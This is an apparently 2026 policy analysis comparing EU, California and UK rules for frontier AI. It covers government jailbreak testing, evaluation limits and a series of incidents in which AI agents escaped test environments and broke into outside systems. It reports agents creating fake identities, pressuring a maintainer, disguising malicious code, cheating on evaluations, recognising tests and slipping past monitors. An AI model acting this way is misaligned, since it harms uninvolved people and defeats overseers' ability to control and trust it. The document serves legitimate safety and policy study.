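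This pattern partly reflects what outsiders can see. California's law makes companies publish documents, so its effect on those documents is easy to find. The most valuable effects of the EU rules would happen in private, for example if an official's question persuaded a company to test a model for another month. The effects of Britain's testing would be even harder to see, since AISI doesn't publish most of its advice and companies rarely say which improvements came from it.

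The most important gap is the lack of evidence on whether the rules change release decisions. A company has no reason to announce that it abandoned a launch because its lawyers thought the risk assessment was too weak, and it has good reason not to disclose that it launched despite a bad assessment. The AI Office could help without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many developers delayed, restricted or changed a model after its officials intervened. AISI could do the same for the models it tests.

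## Whether the rules change how models behave

A company can rewrite its documents, tighten its security and delay a launch without changing how its model behaves. A rule changes the model's behavior only if several conditions are met after it takes effect, and each regime addresses different conditions.

### From a rule to a different model

The imaginary company's model logs in with other people's passwords. For a rule to stop this, five things have to happen. First, somebody has to test the model. Second, the test has to trigger the behavior, which means leaving a password within the model's reach. Third, somebody with authority has to decide to act on the result instead of releasing the model regardless. Fourth, the fix has to make the model leave all stray passwords alone, not just the ones in the test. Fifth, the fix has to still work six months after release, when customers have connected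 the model to tools that nobody at the company has seen.

If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the habit would disappear only about a third of the time. Rules that guaranteed the success of the test step but left the others unchanged would raise that to about 41%.

| Step | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tests the model | Required | Required only if a large developer's framework promises it | Encouraged; AISI tests if the developer agrees |
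| The test finds the fault | Testers must try as hard as a plausible misuser would | Left to the developer | AISI's specialists look for it, within the access and time they get |
| Somebody acts on it | Required if the risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria | Required only if the framework promises it | Encouraged; the company decides |
| The fix works | The company must assess the risk again, and safeguards must withstand deliberate attack | Left to the developer's framework | AISI can test again if the company agrees |
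| The fix lasts | Required monitoring after release, with updated reports | Reports of the most serious incidents only | Further testing by agreement |

The EU sets requirements at every step but mostly relies on the developer to carry them out. In Britain, which sets no requirements, AISI does some of the work itself. One weakness of the British approach is that the testing stops if AISI has to pause its work. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own in the summer, and had only just resumed most of its testing when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October.

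### Faults that AISI found and companies fixed

The best public evidence that a test has changed a product comes from voluntary testing. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had attacked their safeguards. The testers were mainly looking for jailbreaks, ways to get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests.

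AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous material.

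OpenAI says AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with another kind of attack and about half the time could take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

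Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic patched several weaknesses. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem in the safeguards, so Anthropic redesigned the affected part instead of blocking only that attack. The testers had recently used an automated system to find another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it published the account.

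The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in looking responsive. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and deep access but gives no measurements of its own. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits the evaluations with concrete improvements. All four organisations benefit if the work looks useful. Still, the accounts are specific about what failed, and a company has little reason to invent a story about government testers getting past its defences.

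Most of the fixes were to the protections around the model. A better classifier limits what customers can get out of the product, which is what matters for misuse, but the underlying model may be as likely to comply with harmful requests as before. These accounts are therefore much weaker evidence that testing can stop a model from misbehaving on its own, for example by using a stranger's password.

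### A jailbreak for every system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

The jailbreaks became harder to find. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, by testing whether they could be made to help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

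That comparison shows how good safeguards can get, but it doesn't show that testing made them good. AISI doesn't name the two models, which may come from different companies, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. Some other recent systems fell to simple jailbreaks that anybody could find. Even a well-defended model was usually much easier to break on other subjects. (A jailbreak also shows only that the model answered, and the answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner.)

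AISI then checked whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared models' scores on a standard science test with their results in a public jailbreaking competition and found almost no relationship. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This is encouraging for regulators, because a law can require companies to make that effort.

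The improvements may not last. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 may take much less time to break with automation, so the developer has to keep improving it after release.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example.

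### GPT-6 Astra, tested twice

AISI has since moved from testing what a user can get out of a model to testing what the model does unprompted. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI models simulated the whole setting, including the internet, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system.

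AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software the target relies on. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2% of the simulations, creating fake identities and submitting malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

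By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both results can be right, because a model could easily improve in one setting and get worse in another. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose a setting in which other models had recently misbehaved. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which exist to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. The version customers use would have those classifiers, and OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools.

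The disagreement is a good reason for regulators to have someone other than the developer choose some of the tests. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's headline results would have expected Astra to be safer than Sol in AISI's setting too. But finding the fault is only the second of the five steps. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and AISI published its results on 28 September, and those dates don't show whether the finding changed anything in between.

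### No known case from the EU

There is no publicly known case in which an evaluation required by the EU changed a model, though there may well be private ones.

The AI Office has had the power to evaluate models itself only since August 2026, and it is still working out how to use outside experts. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means evaluators working inside the companies. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has made a similar proposal to put EU safety teams inside the labs.

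Four months is too short to judge the AI Office's own testing. But developers' duty to evaluate their models had applied for 16 months by December 2026, while AISI's work with OpenAI went from the first attacks to a published list of fixes in about four months. The EU's confidentiality rules may partly explain why the AI Office has published no such examples, but until it does, the claim that required evaluation changes models rests on the design of the rules.

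### What a test can miss

AISI warned in July 2026 that testing a model with a low token limit can make it look far less capable than it is. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers normally limit how many it can use on a task. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the limit on hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

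The number of tokens a model can use in a test can change a release decision. Suppose a framework restricts any model that can reliably finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. AISI estimated that the best current models could finish tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. The framework would restrict these models only if they were tested with the higher token limit.

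Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a company that never raises its token limit will underestimate each new model by more than the last. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model levelled off within the usual budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's concern that lower-budget evaluations could distort decisions about whether to release models.

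The EU's code should prevent a company from relying on the two-hour result alone, because testers must try as hard as a plausible attacker, and a criminal group can buy tokens too. According to the European Commission's report on how to divide responsibility for risk, the code also requires a company to give the people responsible enough computing power. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test, so a Californian developer could truthfully publish the lower figure, although leaving out the token limit might make its statement misleading. AISI, a public research body, now tests models with several token budgets, including very large ones, and this takes a growing share of its money.

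Scores can also be too high. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so testers need to read the record of what it did as well as count its successes.

Recent models recognise when they are being tested more often than earlier models did, and they may behave better in tests than they would with customers. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results for Astra show about behaviour in other settings.

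### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the imaginary company retrains its model not to use passwords it happens to find. It then gives the model 300 tasks in which a password is available, and the model never uses one. The company would like to announce that the model no longer does this.

If the model still failed 1% of the time, its chance of getting through 300 runs in a row without failing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but they can't rule out a rate just below it. Statisticians call this 1% figure a 95% upper bound, and you can estimate it quickly by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

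The true rate may be zero, but if it is at the upper bound and customers put the model in a million similar situations, it would log in with other people's passwords 10,000 times. The company would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 100 in a million, and three million to lower it to one in a million. Three million runs would be infeasible if each is a long agent task with a large token budget.

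This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what customers will do. But the company might write ten scenarios and run each 30 times. If the model does nearly the same thing whenever it meets the same scenario, the company has learned about only ten situations, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. The customers' situations may not be independent either. One popular software update that leaves passwords in a log file could set off thousands of failures in an afternoon. And an attacker looks for a situation that makes the model fail and then repeats it, rather than choosing situations at random.

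The AI Security Institute's summer incident shows how easily a short test could miss a real problem. The institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had almost a one-in-five chance of seeing no such action.

OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after the launch, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

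### Whether duties on the company reach the model

If tests can't guarantee good behaviour, a sceptic may conclude that rules for companies are irrelevant. Many of those rules don't apply to the model itself. Under the EU's code, for example, companies are supposed to promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's report. The imaginary company could do that well, and its model would still learn the same password.

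But safeguards outside the model can mean that far fewer people get hurt, even if the model behaves no better. If the retrained model attempted 10,000 forbidden logins, and the company ran a monitor that checked each action and blocked 95% of those logins, 500 would go through. If the company also released the model to a tenth of its customers first, about 50 would go through before everybody else had access, and the company could investigate those before expanding the release.

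Keeping a model's weights secure helps keep its other safeguards effective. In tests that AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness and AISI's hardest exercise of this kind so far. AISI stresses in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the public versions. But they suggest what the models could do for someone who stole the weights, because the classifiers and monitors on OpenAI's servers would not come with them.

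OpenAI took such measures with Astra, encrypting and monitoring the model and pausing internal work with it that didn't yet meet the company's new security requirements. Security staff can interrupt activity that a monitor flags as dangerous.

It is uncertain how long monitoring will work. AISI tracks the properties that monitoring depends on, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to attempt sabotage. If the imaginary company's monitor blocked only 80% of the next model's forbidden logins, 2,000 of the 10,000 would get through instead of 500. Labs hurried to lock down their agents after the summer's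 incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment depends on detecting a loss of control, and that the ability to do so has fallen behind what the models can do.

Monitoring also requires the company to run the model on its own servers. Once people can download a model, they can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't patch their copies. The remaining options are to leave dangerous knowledge out during training or not to release the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of downloadable biology models worked well as a safeguard, but that further training by a user might undo the effect.

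Many company duties don't change the model, but they are still useful. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, they may prevent more harm than another round of tests. The regimes differ in how much monitoring and security they require. The EU's code requires monitoring and sets a security standard, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their security. The UK's AISI has tested frontier companies' internal monitors by attacking them and can tell the companies where the gaps are, but companies don't have to use monitors.

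## How each regime dealt with the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Most of the agents were being tested or trained, and no public account mentions a physical injury. California's law apparently did not require reports of any of these incidents. The EU's rules may have required reports of several, but lawyers dispute whether the rules apply to a model that escapes from a test. Britain has no reporting rule, although AISI published a detailed account of an incident in one of its own tests.

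### Break-ins at outside organisations

In May, some of OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its involvement in September and said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

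In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that they got in through a previously unknown security flaw.

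On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. An outside firm had built the exercises. Anthropic says the instructions told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
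- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

The second case is close to what the imaginary company's agent did to its customer's backups. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

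Other developers have had the same problem. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing passwords (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). AISI also lists a reported hack by a Meta model.

### AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

The British incident began as an ordinary test of hacking ability. AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions:

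| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five. Most of its 17 actions belonged to one long sequence, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The 44 runs spread over five models are too few to rule out misbehavior by any of them.

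In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped every run within an hour of noticing, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

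The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it hadn't told the agents what they could not do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it seem that the agent could finish only by going beyond the task, though it misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. The figures therefore don't show how often an ordinary customer would see this behaviour. But because a government body found similar behaviour in its own test, it is less plausible that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether they were.

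AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of what it has done. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

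After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside its task. After 16, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

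Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. An official who only asked these models about right and wrong would have received reassuring answers.

Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its later analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out alongside AISI's and put more of the blame on the model. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

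Anthropic also revised its view of its own incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless and misread the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause of the behavior in the models' training.

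### What each regime required

For each incident, the table shows whether the law applied, whether the developer had to report the incident, and whether it did. EU reports go to the AI Office and are due within five days if the incident was a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the code. California reports go to Cal OES within 15 days.

| Incident | Did EU law cover it? | EU report due? | EU report made? | California | UK |
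|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Disputed | Within 5 days, if covered and serious enough | No formal report, says the Commission | No report due | No duty |
| Medicare portal, June | Probably not, without an effect in the EU | Probably not | None known | No report due | No duty |
| Hugging Face, July | Disputed; the Commission says yes | Within 5 days, if covered | Probably | No report due | No duty |
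| Anthropic's three incidents, disclosed in July | Disputed | Within 5 days, if covered and serious enough | None known, though Anthropic volunteered documents | No report due | No duty |
| AISI's test, July | Possibly | Perhaps not, because the worst attacks failed | None known | No report due | No duty; AISI published a report within days |

The powers to demand more information and to stop a model are much the same for every incident:

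| Power | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand more information | The Commission can demand documents and access; unreleased models are disputed | SB 53 gives Cal OES no such power; the attorney general can investigate a suspected breach | Nobody can under AI law; AISI can ask |
| Stop the model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it on the EU market | Nobody can under SB 53 | Nobody can under AI law; AISI can stop its own tests |

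### Why California required no report

SB 53 applies whether or not a model is on sale, so it can cover an agent that escapes during a test. It also covers harm outside California. If the breach of the Medicare portal had caused a patient's death in Sydney, OpenAI might well have had to report it to Cal OES. But stolen data and deleted files do not count as bodily injury, and none of the incidents came near the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

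The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke this.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and other outsiders. This deception did not require a report because the model did not lie to Anthropic to escape the company's controls. The exception for tests would not have settled the matter, since AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking ability and did not expect the model to use fake identities.

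The Hugging Face hack is a closer case, because OpenAI's agents did get round the company's controls. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, since it can bypass a control without misleading anyone. State officials decided that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, and they were probably right on the wording of the law.

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the record of the PyPI incident. One that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If Mythos 5 had written that reasoning to mislead a monitor, the incident would look much more like the deception SB 53 describes. But Anthropic found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight, and its evidence about what the model internally "believed" is weak.

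These incidents suggest that Cal OES could manage a lower reporting threshold, although supporters of a high one can say that it spares the agency too many trivial reports. California could also have required a report whenever a developer's agent got into an outsider's system without permission. Anthropic found four such incidents in its search of 481 million records. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had more to report, but hardly enough to overwhelm a state agency. Cal OES would also have received details of a bulk data theft that the existing law gave it no right to hear about.

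Other laws did reach some of this conduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

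### Whether the AI Act reaches an escaped test agent

The EU's code covers harms less severe than those SB 53 covers, but the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

On the narrow reading, that exemption covers the Hugging Face hack. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moments when a company sells a product or puts it to use. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

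The Commission reads the Act more broadly but has described its position in two ways. In September it told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. In October an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

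Under the September version, a developer could be in breach just for having a badly secured test environment, whereas under the October version officials would wait to act until something escaped and did damage in Europe.

The Act's wording gives some support to both readings. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which would be strange if the duties began only at release. The narrow reading is also awkward because the EU's code requires demanding tests, many of them before release and, where appropriate, on a version of the model with few safeguards. If the exemption covers all of that work, some of the most dangerous activity the rules require falls outside them.

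But the exemption has no exception for accidents. It does exclude testing "in real world conditions", but this does not help the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory and the agent's break-in at Hugging Face was unplanned. A court might hesitate to uphold a fine of hundreds of millions of euros based on a comparison with a virus.

The Commission probably has the better argument about the Act's purpose, though its opponents' reading is probably closer to the wording of the exemption. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

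The official's test requires an escape followed by an effect on the EU market. The Hugging Face incident meets it because the company has customers in the EU who felt the effects. The Medicare breach probably doesn't, because its known effects were in Australia. Whether Anthropic's incidents meet the test depends on whether any of the victims, or the people whose data the victims held, were in Europe.

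The dispute may not matter for AISI's test, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. By late July Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was on general sale. If the two count as one model, as the later 5.1 versions seem to, Anthropic could no longer call it unreleased. The company would have other defences. AISI was running the model, with safeguards off, and the worst attacks failed, so under the code they could count as near misses that need no separate report.

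### Reports that arrived late or not at all

Even where the Act applies, the developer has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention hacking, and the category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes from the code, which is not itself law.

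It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems breach. Soares writes that Brussels admitted the company had failed to file a required report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report, but it adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI could say that its systems were only looking for internet access, while the people who spent four days cleaning up the site might call the breach serious.

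*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required. The report most likely concerned the Hugging Face incident, the best known at the time. A careful company may well report when in doubt, since a needless report does it little harm and a missing one could bring a fine. But OpenAI behaved differently over RubyGems, so officials can't rely on such caution.

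Reporting deadlines are also a problem, because in both the EU and California they start when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August. A report filed within five days of discovery would still have come seven months after the event, and a company that never searched its records would not owe a report. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June, it waited about three months to tell the Australian government, apparently without breaking any of the three regimes' reporting rules.

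The EU AI Act's scientific panel warned Commissioner Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what, when and how to report after an incident.

A prompt report can also be wrong. Anthropic published a quick and open account on 30 July, but withdrew its main explanation within weeks. The EU's code sensibly allows for this by requiring regular updates and a final report. The British investigation took longer and produced a much better explanation than any report filed after five days could have given. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted records, and the two groups discussed their findings. METR is to review the incident independently.

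This is good evidence for Britain's idea of a research partnership, but with a large qualification. AISI already had the records because it had run the test, whereas it had no right to see OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face hack.

### Who could have stopped the agents

AISI stopped its agents quickly because it controlled the machines they ran on. It isolated those machines and switched off its staff's access to the most capable models. No law gave it that ability, and AISI could not have done the same to an agent running at OpenAI or Anthropic.

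The Commission can order a company to take a model off the EU market, but that would do nothing about a model that only the company's own staff are using. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model concerned and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Cutting off access would have dealt with most of these incidents more directly than a recall.

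The Commission also had a timing problem, because all the incidents in the table happened before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties were already in force, but a company facing a fine would surely dispute how far back the powers reach. The AI Office's formal requests since 24 August, and the cases now in preparation, avoid part of this problem if they focus on what the companies have done since 2 August.

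Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately. His view of its legal powers seems optimistic. As far as is publicly known, none of the three regimes stopped a model because of these incidents. The US government used its export laws to switch off Mythos 5 in June, about a month before AISI's test, but it did so for a different reason.

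### Models inside a company before release

Officials under all the regimes know least about a model in the months before customers get it, while its developer is training it, testing it, and perhaps already using it for research. Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January. Its engineers use it as a coding agent until June, and it goes on sale in July. In March the agent breaks into a supplier's system and copies customer files, but nobody is hurt.

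| | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March | The AI Office has received notice of the model and the company's safety framework | The public can read the framework, which must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks from internal use | AISI knows what the company chooses to tell it |
| After the break-in | Report within 5 days, if the Act applies and the breach is serious | No incident report; the next summary to Cal OES might mention it | No report |
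| By release in July | Full Model Report | Public transparency report, and probably two summaries on internal use | Test results, if the company gave AISI access |

California does better on internal use than its record on incidents suggests. Its law explicitly covers such use, and a developer's framework must address the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. Developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which can inform the state before a model is released, whereas the EU normally receives a Model Report at release. However, a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. If it decided that the theft of a supplier's files had no bearing on catastrophic risk, Cal OES might read two summaries without learning of the theft.

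The EU's code requires more of the company itself. If the code's duties apply in March, the company should investigate the cause of the break-in and retest the agent before its engineers continue. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, these steps are good practice that the Commission can't enforce until July.

In Britain, the business committee has listed companies' internal use of their models among the gaps it wants a law to fill. For now, AISI can test an unreleased model, but only the version it receives, and it may never learn how the company's engineers use the model in their own work.

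The supplier in this example might have to tell a data protection authority about the stolen files, so an official could learn of the theft even if the developer said nothing. But the supplier might not know that an AI agent was responsible. RubyGems dealt with its malicious files in May, but OpenAI did not publicly confirm that its systems were involved until September.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner. The company has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which it announced alongside other changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI no longer treats internet access as the default in its cyber tests, and AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. Both changes are voluntary. According to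 Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the EU's first information requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.
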